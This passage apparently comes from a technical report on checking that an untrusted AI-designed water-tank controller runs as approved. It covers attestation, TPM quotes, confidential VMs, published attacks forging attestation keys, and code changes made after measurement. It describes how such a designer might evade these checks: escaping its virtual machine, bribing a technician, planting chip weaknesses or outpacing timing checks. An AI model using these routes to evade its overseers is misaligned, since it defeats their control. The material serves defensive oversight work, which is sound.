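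Rowe's example is an office computer that must pass a virus scan before it joins a network. The scanner relies on the kernel to show it every file. One program measures the scanner and another measures the kernel. If the scan runs before the kernel is measured, an attacker who took over the kernel months ago can hide the infected folder during the scan, then restore the original kernel and pass the measurement. If both measurements come before the scan, the attacker must instead take over the scanner or the kernel between its measurement and the scan, or already control one of the measuring programs.

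To state the general result, let t be the component under examination. D₁(t) contains the components that measure t and any software those measurers rely on while they run. D₂(t) contains the components that stand in the same relation to the members of D₁(t). Suppose that a component other than the root of trust measures t, that every member of D₁(t) has already undergone a measurement, and that no measurement reveals any corruption. If t was nevertheless corrupt when its measurement took place, at least one of the following is true:

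- The attacker corrupted a member of D₁(t) after that member's own measurement and before the measurement of t.
- The attacker corrupted a member of D₂(t) before the measurement of t.

Rowe calls this the "recent or deep" theorem. The proof supposes that t was corrupt but its measurement looked good. Then its measurer, or software the measurer relied on, must have been corrupt when t was measured. That component had passed an earlier measurement. Either the attacker corrupted it after that earlier measurement, which is the recent case, or it was already corrupt and something deeper failed to reveal this, which is the deep case.

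In the tank's computer, the firmware measures the boot loader, the boot loader measures the kernel, and the kernel measures the controller. To get a substituted controller past its measurement, an attacker would have to take over the kernel in the seconds after it is measured and before it measures the controller, or take over the boot loader in the few seconds after its own measurement. Either is much harder than replacing a file on the disk.

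The theorem assumes that an intact measurer running on intact software always recognises a corrupt target and never raises a false alarm. Comparing file hashes comes close to this, but virus scanning doesn't. The theorem also requires that components not depend on one another in a circle, although Rowe notes that such circles are surprisingly common in production systems. It excludes attacks on the root of trust, which would make every measurement meaningless.

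"Recent" can also be misleading, because it means recent relative to the measurement, and a boot measurement may be months old when the appraiser asks for it. The attacker has to hurry during the appraisal only if the upper layers are measured after the appraiser's request. In that case, the appraiser can limit the attacker's time by setting a deadline.

The appraiser must also know the order of the measurements. Each TPM register preserves the order of its own entries, but the final values of two registers don't show which one received its entries first. Rowe (2016), in *Principles of Layered Attestation*, proposes combining the evidence in a way that addresses this problem. Under certain assumptions about the intact measurers, if evidence in this form shows no corruption, then either the measurements went from the bottom up or the attacker had to corrupt a component recently or in a deep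 layer.

### The request and the quote

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the Internet's technical standards, has published a common vocabulary for the rest of the process. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, define these roles, among others:

| Role | Task | At the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The controller's computer |
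| Verifier (the appraiser) | Judges the evidence under a policy | A server in the control room |
| Relying party | Acts on the appraiser's result | The small computer in the valve |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware that produces the evidence | The computer's manufacturer |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | The firmware vendor, and the team that checked the controller's proof |

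To check the tank's computer, the appraiser generates a *nonce*, a random number used only once, and sends it with a request for the register values. The TPM signs the values and the nonce together, using a private key that never leaves the chip. The computer returns the signed result, called a *quote*, with the event log.

The appraiser first checks the signature, because any change to the quote after signing invalidates the signature. It then checks the nonce. A wrong nonce suggests that the computer has resent an old quote from before it was compromised. Next, the appraiser replays the log to check that it produces the signed register values, and compares the log entries with the reference values. It also rejects a reply that took too long. If any of these checks fails, Fedorkow and colleagues advise against trusting the device.

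A correct nonce proves that the TPM signed the quote after the nonce was created, but not that the measurements are equally recent. If the computer last started in March, a quote from June contains the measurements from March. Birkholz and colleagues note that a nonce doesn't show how much time passed between taking a measurement and collecting it for the report. Signed timestamps can help, but they need a clock that the appraiser can trust.

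The appraiser also has to know whose key signed the quote. The TPM generates its keys inside the chip. The manufacturer then signs a certificate that links the public key to the machine's serial number. The appraiser follows the chain of signatures from this certificate to a manufacturer's root key it already trusts.

Fedorkow and colleagues describe a design with two keys. An identity key proves, when the connection opens, that the appraiser has reached the machine with a particular serial number. An attestation key signs only quotes. With a single general-purpose key, malicious software could write a false quote and have the TPM sign it as ordinary data.

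Both certificates must carry the same serial number. Otherwise, an infected computer could prove its own identity and then pass along a quote from a clean computer. Certificates can't stop a thief from moving a genuine TPM into a counterfeit machine, so the owner also has to protect the device physically.

### From an appraisal to control of the valve

The appraiser's result becomes useful when another system acts on it. Birkholz and colleagues list control of dangerous physical equipment as an intended use, where a device attached to the equipment can refuse commands unless the sender has passed an appraisal. At the tank, the valve's computer would treat the controller as unauthorised until it received a positive result.

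The valve's computer may be too simple to interpret an event log. The appraiser can do this instead and sign a short result, leaving the valve's computer only one signature to check. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the controller's computer obtains the signed result and presents it to the valve's computer. In the background-check model, the valve's computer forwards the controller's evidence to the appraiser and receives the result directly.

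Under either model, the operators must decide what happens when the appraiser is unreachable. The tank's only danger is overflow, so the valve can safely shut off the inflow. The same rule could be dangerous in a plant that needs a constant supply of cooling water.

Operators can also enforce the decision with a secret key. The valve accepts only commands authenticated with that key, and a server releases the key to the controller's computer only after the computer passes appraisal. A substituted controller may still start, but it can't open the valve. Manufacturers can protect machine-learning models similarly, by sending the decryption key only to devices that pass.

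A TPM can apply a similar rule without a server by releasing a stored key only when a register has a particular value. But a routine software update changes the value and locks the machine out of its own key. Unmitigated Risk describes tying the key to the security team's signature on a set of approved values. The team can then approve an update by signing a new set.

A program can keep using a key or a positive result after the program's condition has changed, so both should expire. Birkholz and colleagues also describe a hardware timer that forces a reboot unless it regularly receives fresh evidence of the system's health. At the tank, a forced reboot would make the computer repeat the whole measured sequence with the valve closed.

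### Confidential virtual machines

The tank's operators might instead run the controller on another company's server. Such a server usually runs many virtual machines under a *hypervisor*, a program that can normally read and change all their memory. Cloud providers often supply a virtual TPM, a program that imitates the chip, but a compromised hypervisor can compromise any virtual TPM it hosts.

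Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain how SEV-SNP, a feature of AMD's server processors, means the appraiser does not have to trust the hypervisor. SEV-SNP is a *trusted execution environment*, which isolates a program from the rest of the machine and can attest to what was loaded. It encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never has and detects attempts to tamper with that memory.

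In an ordinary measured boot, each piece of software measures the next. With SEV-SNP, a small security processor on the same chip measures the virtual machine's initial memory, page by page, before the machine starts. In simplified form, it computes:

new digest = SHA-384(old digest ‖ hash of the page ‖ address ‖ page type ‖ permissions)

This is the extend operation with more information in each step, so the result depends on each page's location in memory as well as its contents and order. In a typical launch, the measurement covers the virtual machine's firmware, the kernel and its command line, the initial file system and the initial state of the processor. It doesn't cover disks that the machine opens later or programs that it downloads. The tank controller must therefore be part of the initial image, or measured software in that image must check the controller's hash before loading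 it.

The virtual machine can then request a signed report, which serves as the quote. The report includes the digest, the versions of the processor's firmware, and 64 bytes that the virtual machine chooses. If these bytes contain the appraiser's nonce, the report can't be a replay. They can also contain a hash of the public key for the virtual machine's encrypted connection, which shows the appraiser that the connection ends inside the measured machine. To include both the nonce and the key, the virtual machine can hash them together.

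AMD's root key signs a key for each processor family, and that key signs a certificate for each chip at a particular firmware version. Asad and colleagues advise the appraiser to keep its own copy of the root key, because an attacker on the network could supply a false one. The appraiser should also check for revoked certificates, reject old firmware with known flaws, and confirm that debugging was off.

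A report can reveal a wrong image only after that image has started running. To keep a wrong image from starting, the owner can sign an *identity block* that contains the expected digest, and the security processor will refuse to start a virtual machine that doesn't match it. This resembles secure boot, except that the check applies to the exact contents of the image. The hypervisor might leave the block out, so the appraiser should check that the report contains the hash of the owner's key.

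SEV-SNP has two limits that are important for a controller. The hypervisor still controls when the virtual machine runs, so it could pause the controller for longer than ε = 1 second. This would break the proof's timing assumption, but the report would remain valid. Sensor readings also pass through devices that the hypervisor controls, and the virtual machine generally can't check whether they are true unless the sensor authenticates its own messages.

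### Missing reference values for firmware

Even an appraiser who does all of this correctly may not know what the firmware's measurement should be. Unmitigated Risk reports that no public database of known-good TPM measurements exists and that most manufacturers don't publish their own. The post doesn't include a survey of vendors, but the Linux Plumbers Conference slides *What does Remote Attestation buy you* raise the same problem. Their to-do list includes requests for system vendors to publish values for register 0, which covers the firmware, and for device and operating-system vendors to publish hashes for their parts.

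The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Reference Integrity Manifest Specification* defines a file format for publishing reference values for PCs. A more general IETF format was still a draft in early 2026, according to its *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*. The design by Fedorkow and colleagues requires software suppliers to provide signed reference values, but their document is informational, so a supplier can ignore it.

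Some vendors publish reference values. NVIDIA's *TPM Reference Measurements* describes them for each software and firmware release, but only for registers whose values stay the same across machines and configurations. Other register values can differ between two boots of identical software because the computer may initialise its drivers in a different order. The logs pose a further difficulty, since some firmware entries contain only a memory address and a size, and some vendors add data in undocumented formats.

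The number of valid combinations of register values also grows quickly. Unmitigated Risk gives the example of a fleet with 3 firmware versions, 2 boot loaders, 4 kernels and 3 initial file systems, which has 3 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 72 combinations for one hardware model and 360 for five. If the appraiser checks the log entries separately, it needs only 3 + 2 + 4 + 3 = 12 component hashes per model. The attestation services of Intel, Google and Microsoft Azure all check properties of the log instead of exact register values.

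Organisations without published reference values usually record the measurements of a machine they believe to be clean and use those instead. The tank's operators need to do this only for the firmware and perhaps the boot loader, since they can compute the hashes of the kernel and the controller themselves. If they recorded the firmware's measurement when the computer arrived, a later match would show that the firmware hadn't changed since delivery. But if someone had altered the firmware before delivery, the altered version's measurement would become the reference, and every appraisal would pass. In Rowe's terms, the missing reference value leaves a gap in the deep layer on which the other measurements depend.

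Confidential virtual machines have less of this problem, because the owner chooses the whole initial image and can compute its digest in advance. This requires a reproducible build of every component, and the owner must still rely on AMD for the security processor's firmware.

### What a valid quote establishes about the tank

If the quote passes every check, the appraiser knows that the computer with the expected serial number loaded the expected firmware, boot loader, kernel and controller when it last started, with settings including m = 10 and ε = 1. This conclusion depends on an uncompromised root of trust and a secret signing key, and researchers have forged reports for some AMD chips. It also applies only to the moment of loading, because later changes in memory don't alter the registers.

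The quote identifies the controller but provides no evidence that the controller is correct. Asad and colleagues point out that attestation will accurately report the measurement of an image even if the image contains a hidden backdoor. If nobody has examined a program, attestation can only confirm that the computer loaded it.

For the tank controller, the proof and binary verification supply the missing evidence about one file, and the quote shows that the computer loaded this file. The firmware, the boot loader and the kernel's start-up code have no such proof, so a matching hash shows only that they are the versions the operators chose to accept.

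Neither the proof nor the quote shows that the tank and its surroundings match the environment model. If the level sensor starts reading 0.5 too low, the next quote will contain the same register values as the last.

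## Whether the hardware that signs the report can be trusted

A quote can be trusted only while its signing key stays secret. A thief who copied the key from the tank's computer could start a controller with m = 12, write a report listing the approved measurements, include the appraiser's nonce and sign the result. Every check would pass, and the server would release the key that authorises commands to the valve.

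Between September 2025 and May 2026, researchers published several attacks on the attestation of Intel and AMD server processors. WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail each use an *interposer*, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot, so the attacker has to open the machine. Another attack, on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, needs only software.

### Why the memory encryption leaks

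A trusted execution environment encrypts its memory partly because someone with access to the machine could read the memory chips directly. Three such environments are Intel's SGX, which isolates part of a program, and Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which each isolate a whole virtual machine. On current servers, all three use *deterministic* encryption. Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor* that, under the same key, identical data at the same physical address always produces the same ciphertext.

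An observer who can't decrypt the memory can therefore still tell when a value repeats. Suppose the tank's controller keeps a 1 at some address while the valve is open and a 0 while it is closed. Anyone who watches both the valve and the memory traffic soon learns which ciphertext means "open". WireTap and TEE.fail apply this idea to programs that compute cryptographic signatures, where recognisable intermediate values reveal the secret key.

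The processor also cannot detect outdated data, a weakness that Battering RAM exploits. If the address that holds m contained 12 during a test and 10 afterwards, a device on the memory connection could restore the old ciphertext, and the controller would read 12 again.

Intel's earlier version of SGX, for desktop processors, was more resistant than the later server version. Its ciphertext changed with every write, and a tree of checks detected altered or outdated memory. But the tree took up memory and slowed the machine. Intel's *Supporting Intel(r) SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (2021) presents the server design as a trade-off between performance and security. Chuang, Seto and colleagues report in *TEE.fail* that the server version gave up the stronger protection and raised the limit on encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

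### Three attacks through the memory slots

Researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University used WireTap against SGX on third-generation Xeon servers, which have DDR4 memory. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, puts the attack's cost at under $1,000 and its duration at under 45 minutes. With the extracted key, the researchers forged SGX quotes that Intel's checking library accepted. They used a forged quote to join the test version of the Secret Network blockchain and received its consensus seed, one of the secrets that attestation was supposed to protect.

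Battering RAM, developed by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, is cheaper. KU Leuven puts its cost at less than 50 euros. It works against both SGX and SEV-SNP on DDR4 servers. The same team's earlier attack, BadRAM, made a memory module report twice its real size, so that two addresses pointed to the same memory location. Intel and AMD responded with software fixes. Battering RAM's interposer behaves normally while the machine starts and redirects addresses only later, when the attacker flips a switch (The Hacker News, 2025). The attacker can then corrupt protected memory or replay its old contents. Intel acknowledges that on SGX this gives arbitrary read and write access, and the attacker can then target the attestation keys.

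TEE.fail extends WireTap to DDR5, the memory in newer servers. Chuang and colleagues attacked fifth-generation Xeon and AMD Zen 5 processors with second-hand equipment costing less than $1,000. Earlier estimates for such a set-up were around $170,000. The attacker must also control the operating system's kernel, according to the account in Schneier (2025), *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, but a dishonest owner of the machine already does. The attack takes three minutes according to that account and about 15 minutes according to the Ritual engineer.

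On Intel machines, the team extracted the *provisioning certification key*, which a machine uses to certify its attestation keys. They could then sign any SGX or TDX report. According to the Ritual engineer, one forged TDX quote contained nonsensical measurements and still received Intel's highest rating, UpToDate.

The AMD result was narrower. Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key that a program was using inside a confidential virtual machine, despite a new AMD feature that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor, but they don't report extracting AMD's attestation key. TEE.fail therefore shows that an attacker can steal secrets from a protected program on AMD, which is serious, but not that an attacker can forge an AMD quote. Intel's attestation keys are easier to reach this way because, as Sakurai notes, SGX and TDX hold them in main memory.

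The UpToDate rating is supposed to show an appraiser that a machine has the current security fixes, and the machine in the TEE.fail experiment had them. But software updates don't stop an interposer from reading the memory traffic of a processor that is working as designed. Once the attacker has the key, forged quotes get the same rating, because the key's certificate still describes a fully updated machine.

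### How one CPU key undermines GPU attestation

Large AI models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs). Several Nvidia server GPUs, including the H100 and B100, can protect a model while it runs and produce their own attestation reports. However, Nvidia's scheme relies on a confidential virtual machine on the CPU, as the TEE.fail researchers explain in SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* also notes that the GPU's report doesn't identify the virtual machine using the GPU.

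An attacker with a stolen Intel key can run the work on an unprotected machine, forge a TDX quote for a virtual machine that doesn't exist, and attach a genuine report from a GPU in another computer. The quote and the GPU report each pass their own check. Chuang and colleagues used this method to run a language-model interface and a programming notebook without protection. Both passed Nvidia's attestation, and the attack didn't require extracting a key from a GPU.

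An appraiser checking whether an approved AI model ran in a protected environment could therefore accept evidence from two unrelated machines, neither of which ran the model under protection.

### What the vendors promise

Intel and AMD place these physical attacks outside their *threat model*, the attackers and methods a product is meant to withstand. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the method extends to fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, but does not change the company's position. For WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel declined to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. It recommends an optional integrity mode on newer Xeons, which can help against attacks that redirect addresses. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has also indicated it cannot change the encryption engine in existing processors through a microcode update.

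AMD plans no mitigation for TEE.fail, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). However, it sometimes mitigates attacks outside its threat model. In December 2025 it released firmware fixes for another attack that needed physical access, as an extra layer of defence. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists these fixes.

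The vendors never promised protection against an attacker with an interposer, and Asad and colleagues argue that the new attacks confirm the decision to exclude physical access from the threat model. But excluding it means assuming that nobody hostile can reach the machine, and an ordinary quote provides no evidence of that. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* described this problem in June 2025, a few months before WireTap. Many blockchain networks had let anyone with a valid quote join, so the people they needed protection from often had the machines at home.

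### Extracting AMD's root key seed with software

The attack on EPYC Milan uses powers that the attacker already has under SEV-SNP's threat model, and it doesn't depend on this excluded assumption. It also defeats a protection that AMD built for this situation.

Before SEV-SNP, each AMD chip signed its reports with one fixed key. An attacker could install old firmware with a known flaw, use the flaw to copy the key, and sign reports for any firmware version. SEV-SNP instead derives a different key for each version from a secret *root seed* in the chip. In simplified form, for one layer of firmware, the value for security version v is:

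kᵥ = H²⁵⁵⁻ᵛ(root seed)

The exponent is the number of times the chip applies the hash function H. Version 10 receives a value hashed 245 times, and version 9 receives one hashed 246 times. Version 10 can compute version 9's value with one more hash, but nobody can run the hash backwards. A flaw in version 9 therefore doesn't expose the key for version 10. But an attacker who obtains the root seed can compute the keys for every version.

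Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted this seed from EPYC 7413 processors, which are part of Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP. The attacker needs full control of the host's software and the ability to change the firmware in the motherboard's flash memory. Administrators can change that firmware through the server's management controller, so the attacker doesn't have to open the machine or buy special equipment.

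The attack first uses MilanLaunchy, which exploits a flaw that AMD disclosed in 2021 to run unauthorised code on the chip's security processor under old firmware. BadFuse can then obtain the seed because AMD had blocked direct reads of the chip's sensitive fuses but had not properly blocked writes to them. With the seed, the attacker can forge a valid report for any firmware version.

AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* calls the first part a legacy attack and notes that it doesn't work on firmware from MilanPI 1.0.0.3 onwards. When Shen and Qin reported BadFuse, AMD replied that no action was necessary, because the attack depends on MilanLaunchy and therefore on a flaw that was already public. That reply overlooks attackers who can load older firmware. Under SEV-SNP's threat model the attacker may control the host, and Shen and Qin point out that the chip's permanent start-up code doesn't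 prevent a return to old firmware, so even a fully updated machine can be made to run the vulnerable version.

Rejecting quotes from old firmware doesn't solve the problem either. The machine in the TEE.fail experiment was up to date. On Milan, an attacker who has the chip's root seed can compute the key for whichever version the appraiser requires, so the version number in the report may be false. AMD tells customers to use the attestation report to confirm that the mitigation for a separate microcode flaw is active, but the same attacker could forge that confirmation too.

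Shen and Qin tested one processor model on one motherboard, and they claim the result only for Milan. Other researchers had already extracted such seeds from several AMD generations by disturbing the chip's voltage, but that attack generally required opening the machine.

### Adding evidence about the machine's location

Until chip makers change the memory encryption, an appraiser can reduce the risk from interposers by accepting quotes only from machines in well-guarded places. An ordinary quote doesn't show where the machine is. Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, and the Ritual engineer notes that anyone could run it in a basement and get a TDX quote that looks exactly like one from Google's data centre.

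In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) propose adding evidence from a TPM. The cloud provider certifies the TPMs in its data centres. The confidential virtual machine's report is linked to a TPM's signing key, and the appraiser checks that the measurements from both sources match. Otherwise an attacker could combine a genuine TPM quote from a data centre with a TDX quote from a machine at home.

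Rezabek and colleagues proved in a formal model that their design prevents such combinations even when the host's software is malicious. They built a version for TDX on Google Cloud. It doesn't yet work with SEV-SNP, which lacks the registers for measurements taken after launch. They argue that the provider can be trusted because it would lose more in reputation and future revenue by tampering with its own machines than it could gain. This argument seems reasonable for a large company's policy, but less so for a single employee with access to the servers.

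TEE Anchor, Sakurai's proposal, needs no TPM. It uses the unique identifier of each processor, the *chip ID*:

1. An organisation checks the manufacturer's evidence for each of its machines and reads the chip ID.
2. It signs a certificate for that chip ID and publishes it.
3. The appraiser checks the machine's quote in the usual way.
4. The appraiser then compares the chip ID in the quote, or in the manufacturer's certificate for the signing key, with the one in the organisation's certificate.

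If an attacker steals a key from a machine at home, the manufacturer's certificate links that key to the wrong chip ID, and the last step fails. The organisation can also withdraw its own certificate as soon as it sells a machine or suspects a compromise, without waiting for the manufacturer. In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel machines. The design also covers AMD and Arm processors, although the Arm test used an emulator.

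Intel has a similar scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsement, for its own processors. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes it as a signed statement that a particular platform belongs to a named owner. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, which is separate from the paper despite its name, keeps a joint registry of chip IDs and locations. According to the Ritual engineer, only the registry's first level works so far, in which human witnesses confirm who controls the hardware.

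| Evidence | What it adds | Whom the appraiser must trust | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary quote | The software that the machine loaded | The chip maker | Physical attacks by anyone who can reach the machine |
| Proof of Cloud | The machine is in a known provider's data centre | The chip maker, the cloud provider and the TPM | Physical attacks by the provider or its staff |
| TEE Anchor | A named organisation manages the machine | The chip maker and the organisation | Poor physical security, or tampering before delivery |
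| Proof of Cloud Alliance, first level | Witnesses saw who controls the hardware | The chip maker, the witnesses and the registry | Changes after the witnesses' visit |

None of this fully addresses the Milan attack. If the attacker takes over the software on a server the organisation has endorsed, a forged report will contain the right chip ID and pass TEE Anchor's check. One version of Proof of Cloud also measures the hypervisor, which might reveal a tampered host, but it doesn't support SEV-SNP, so it can't be used on Milan.

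### When the program is under suspicion

Vendors designed confidential computing for customers who trust their program but not the owner of the machine. SEV-SNP therefore treats the hypervisor, other customers, and the provider's network and storage as potentially hostile. The water tank's operators, by contrast, own the computer and want it to work properly, but they have no reason to trust the AI that designed the controller.

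Interposer attacks are a smaller concern for them. A designer that exists only as software can't open a case and insert a circuit board, and operators who keep the computer in a locked room don't need a certificate to know where it is. The risk increases if the designer can act through people, for example by persuading or paying a maintenance technician. The device costs 50 euros, so its price wouldn't be much of an obstacle.

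Software-only attacks matter more here because they need no accomplice. The Milan attack requires control of the host, which a controller confined to its virtual machine doesn't have. But the AI designer could get that control if the operators also let it administer the server or write the server's deployment scripts. It could also find a way out of the virtual machine, much as OpenAI's models got out of their test environment.

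Switching from a confidential virtual machine to an ordinary TPM doesn't remove the risk of a stolen key. Sakurai points to TPM-Fail, a 2020 attack on TPM attestation that needs no physical access. But the operators, unlike a remote cloud customer, can inspect and change the machine themselves. They can block remote changes to its firmware, reinstall the official firmware image directly, or avoid the Milan generation. They can also remove the disk, connect it to a separate computer and hash the controller there, a check that doesn't depend on any signing key in the original machine.

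Confidential computing can hinder an honest owner, because the encryption that hides a program from a hostile hypervisor also hides it from tools the operators might use to inspect it if it seems suspicious. If the controller runs on their own premises, an ordinary computer with a TPM may suit them better.

All of these precautions assume that the designer had no part in making the chip. That may not remain true, since Hickey's AI agents have already produced a processor design for manufacture. If an untrusted designer put a hidden weakness in the circuit that protects the signing key, the manufacturer could still issue a genuine certificate for the chip. TEE Anchor would correctly confirm that the expected processor belonged to the expected organisation, but the designer could forge the processor's quotes.

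Customers would find it hard to detect such a weakness. AMD does not document publicly how it protects the root seed, so Shen and Qin had to reverse-engineer the mechanism to find what appears to have been an honest mistake. Operators who suspect that the AI designer influenced one chip could require a second quote from a TPM whose supplier did not use that AI.

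## Changes made after the measurement

The third assumption about the tank is that nothing alters the controller's code after it loads. Measured boot hashes the code only as it loads, so a quote will still list the approved hash if someone changes the code an hour later. The interval between checking something and relying on it is the *check-to-use gap*, which researchers usually call TOCTOU, for "time of check, time of use".

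### Changing one byte of a measured program

In 2008, Bratus, D'Cunha and colleagues used a small login program in *TOCTOU, Traps, and Trusted Computing* to show that code can change after it is measured. They let the computer load and measure the program, then changed one byte in memory, which turned a jump-if-equal instruction into a jump-if-not-equal. The program then accepted any wrong password, while the TPM's register still held the original program's measurement. When they unloaded the attacking software, it restored the byte, so a later measurement would also have found nothing wrong.

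The attack needs some control over the kernel's page tables, which map each program's addresses to physical memory and record which pages the program may write. Bratus and colleagues used the tables in three ways. They gave the attacking program a writable view of the victim's memory, pointed the victim's addresses at memory containing other code, and marked the victim's own code as writable. The first method leaves the victim's page tables unchanged, so monitoring them would not reveal it.

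One proposal connects the TPM to the memory management unit, the part of the processor that uses page tables. The unit would interrupt the processor whenever a write or a new mapping could affect measured code, and the interrupt handler would extend the TPM's register. One version of the design hashes the altered code each time and adds the new hash to the register. The other adds a random number at the first change and then stops monitoring. The implementation uses the second version because it is faster and still gives the appraiser enough information. An attacker can restore the code but can't return the register to its approved value, so every later quote fails until the machine restarts.

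The prototype used a hypervisor to imitate the modified processor. It detected all three attacks, and Bratus and colleagues describe the slowdown as almost negligible. However, the prototype didn't cover direct memory access, so a faulty network card in the tank's computer could still overwrite the controller's rule unnoticed.

### Repeated checks

Operators without special hardware can measure the running code repeatedly. Suppose a program hashes the tank controller's memory at one random moment in every 600-second period. If an attacker alters the code for 30 seconds within one period, the check catches the alteration with probability 30/600, or 5 per cent. If the attacker repeats this in separate periods, the chance of being caught at least once first exceeds 50 per cent at the fourteenth attempt, since 0.95¹⁴ is about 0.49. But one attempt is enough to flood the tank. At level 7, an altered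 rule that sets the inflow to 5 fills the tank in 0.6 seconds, and the chance of a check in that time is 0.1 per cent.

Even these odds assume that the attacker can't tell when a check is about to happen. In *New Results for Timing-Based Attestation* (2012), Kovah, Kallenberg and colleagues list three things an attacker needs to be certain of escaping detection: advance notice of the measurement, an unmeasured place to hide during it, and a way to return soon afterwards. An attacker who controls the kernel of the tank's computer may get advance notice from the appraiser's request, and can restore the original code before hashing begins.

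Checking often enough to catch every alteration is very expensive. De Oliveira Nunes, Rattanavipanon and colleagues (2020), in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*, worked out the cost for a microcontroller, a cheap single-chip computer of the kind that might operate the valve. They supposed that the fastest useful attack takes a million processor cycles, so the application can run for less than a million cycles between checks. Hashing 4 kilobytes of code takes 3.6 million cycles, about half a second at 8 megahertz. The share of the processor's time left for the application is then less than

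10⁶ / (10⁶ + 3.6 × 10⁶) = 21.7 per cent

The assumed attack is also slow. Changing a single output, which could be enough to open a valve, probably takes far fewer than a million cycles.

If the checking program runs on the suspect machine, an attacker can alter that program too. *Timing-based attestation* tries to detect such alterations by timing the program's response. The appraiser sends a nonce, and the program computes a checksum of its own code in an order that depends on the nonce. To return the right checksum from altered code, an attacker has to add instructions to a loop that runs millions of times, and the appraiser can measure the resulting delay.

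Kovah and colleagues tested this on 31 identical office computers, ten network links away from the server. A reply from an untampered computer took about 111 milliseconds. Their best forged reply took only 1.7 per cent longer on average, but the server could still distinguish the two.

Kovah and colleagues also defeated their own check. The attacking code removed its changes before the checksum began, put itself first in a queue of postponed Windows tasks, and reinstalled itself as soon as the check released the processor. In a separate attack, a laptop that normally replied in 128 milliseconds forwarded the request to a faster computer and returned the answer in 111 milliseconds. They acknowledge that nobody can prove a checksum program is as fast as possible. An attacker who finds a faster version can use the time saved to hide the forgery. The method is therefore a poor defence against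 an AI designer that may be better at optimising code than the people who wrote the check.

### Recording every write to code memory

RATA, a design proposed by De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, adds a small circuit that monitors writes to program memory, whether they come from the processor or from a device with direct memory access. RATA works on microcontrollers that run instructions only from program memory, which is separate from data memory. An attacker must therefore write to program memory to change the code, and write there again to restore it. Because the circuit monitors both writes, RATA doesn't depend on checking at the right moment.

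The version with a clock works as follows:

1. Whenever anything writes to program memory, the circuit copies the current time into a reserved location called the latest modification time, or LMT. Software can't change the clock.
2. If software tries to write to the LMT, the circuit resets the microcontroller.
3. To check the device, the appraiser sends a challenge, which serves as a nonce.
4. Trusted code in read-only memory computes H = HMAC(KDF(K, challenge), program memory). K is a secret key that the device shares with the appraiser, KDF derives a one-time key from it, and HMAC is a hash that nobody can compute without the key. The LMT is part of program memory, so H covers it.
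5. The appraiser computes the expected H from the approved code and the reported LMT. It also checks that the LMT is earlier than t₀, the start of the period it is asking about.

Suppose the operators installed the controller on 1 March, and on 10 May an attacker altered its code for 30 seconds and then restored it. The code is correct again, but the LMT is now 10 May instead of 1 March. The next appraisal is certain to reveal the alteration, even if that appraisal takes place weeks later.

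Many microcontrollers have no secure clock, so the second version uses the appraiser's challenges in place of timestamps. The circuit records that a write to program memory has occurred and, when the next authenticated request arrives, copies that request's challenge into the LMT. If there has been no write, the LMT keeps the old challenge.

For example, the appraiser sends challenge 41 on Monday, 42 on Tuesday and 43 on Wednesday. If the LMT contains 41 on Wednesday, the code hasn't changed since Monday's check. If it contains 43, something wrote to program memory after Tuesday's check. The device must authenticate each request and never accept the same challenge twice. Otherwise an attacker could alter the code, send challenge 41 again and make the change appear to have happened before Monday's check.

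| | With a clock | Without a clock |
|---|---|---|
| What the appraiser learns | When the latest change happened | Between which two checks it happened |
| Additional logic | 1.4% | 3.8% |
| Additional registers | 1.4% | 4.8% |
| Reserved memory | 128 bits | 512 bits |

The hardware percentages compare the whole design, including the attestation system underneath, with an unmodified processor. RATA adds no running time to an appraisal and can shorten it. If the LMT hasn't changed, the device only needs to authenticate its 32 bytes, which is about ten times faster than hashing 4 kilobytes of code.

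The security argument has two parts. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues wrote the circuit's rules in temporal logic, which describes how a system may behave over time. One rule for the version with a clock is:

G{ write to program memory ↔ update LMT }

G means "at all times", and ↔ means "if and only if". A program called a model checker confirmed in under a second that both versions of the circuit obey their rules. The second part, a written cryptographic proof, shows that anyone who could hide an alteration from such a circuit could also forge a report in VRASED, the formally verified attestation system that RATA builds on. Both parts assume that the hardware works as designed and that nobody physically tampers with it.

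RATA reports an alteration but doesn't stop it, so the tank could overflow long before the next appraisal. The operators could instead block all writes to program memory. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues reject this for microcontrollers in general because it would make remote updates impossible. For a single controller that a technician can visit, blocking writes seems worth the loss of remote updates. On a larger computer running seL4, the kernel's integrity theorem offers similar protection if its conditions on capabilities and direct memory access are met.

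### Recording the path through the program

An attacker can also misuse code without changing it. When a program calls a function, it usually stores a return address in data memory so the processor can continue from the right place afterwards. If an attacker overwrites this address, the processor continues somewhere else in the same code. In the tank's controller, the processor could jump to the instruction that opens the valve, skipping the comparison with (m − x)/ε. RATA would correctly report that program memory hadn't changed.

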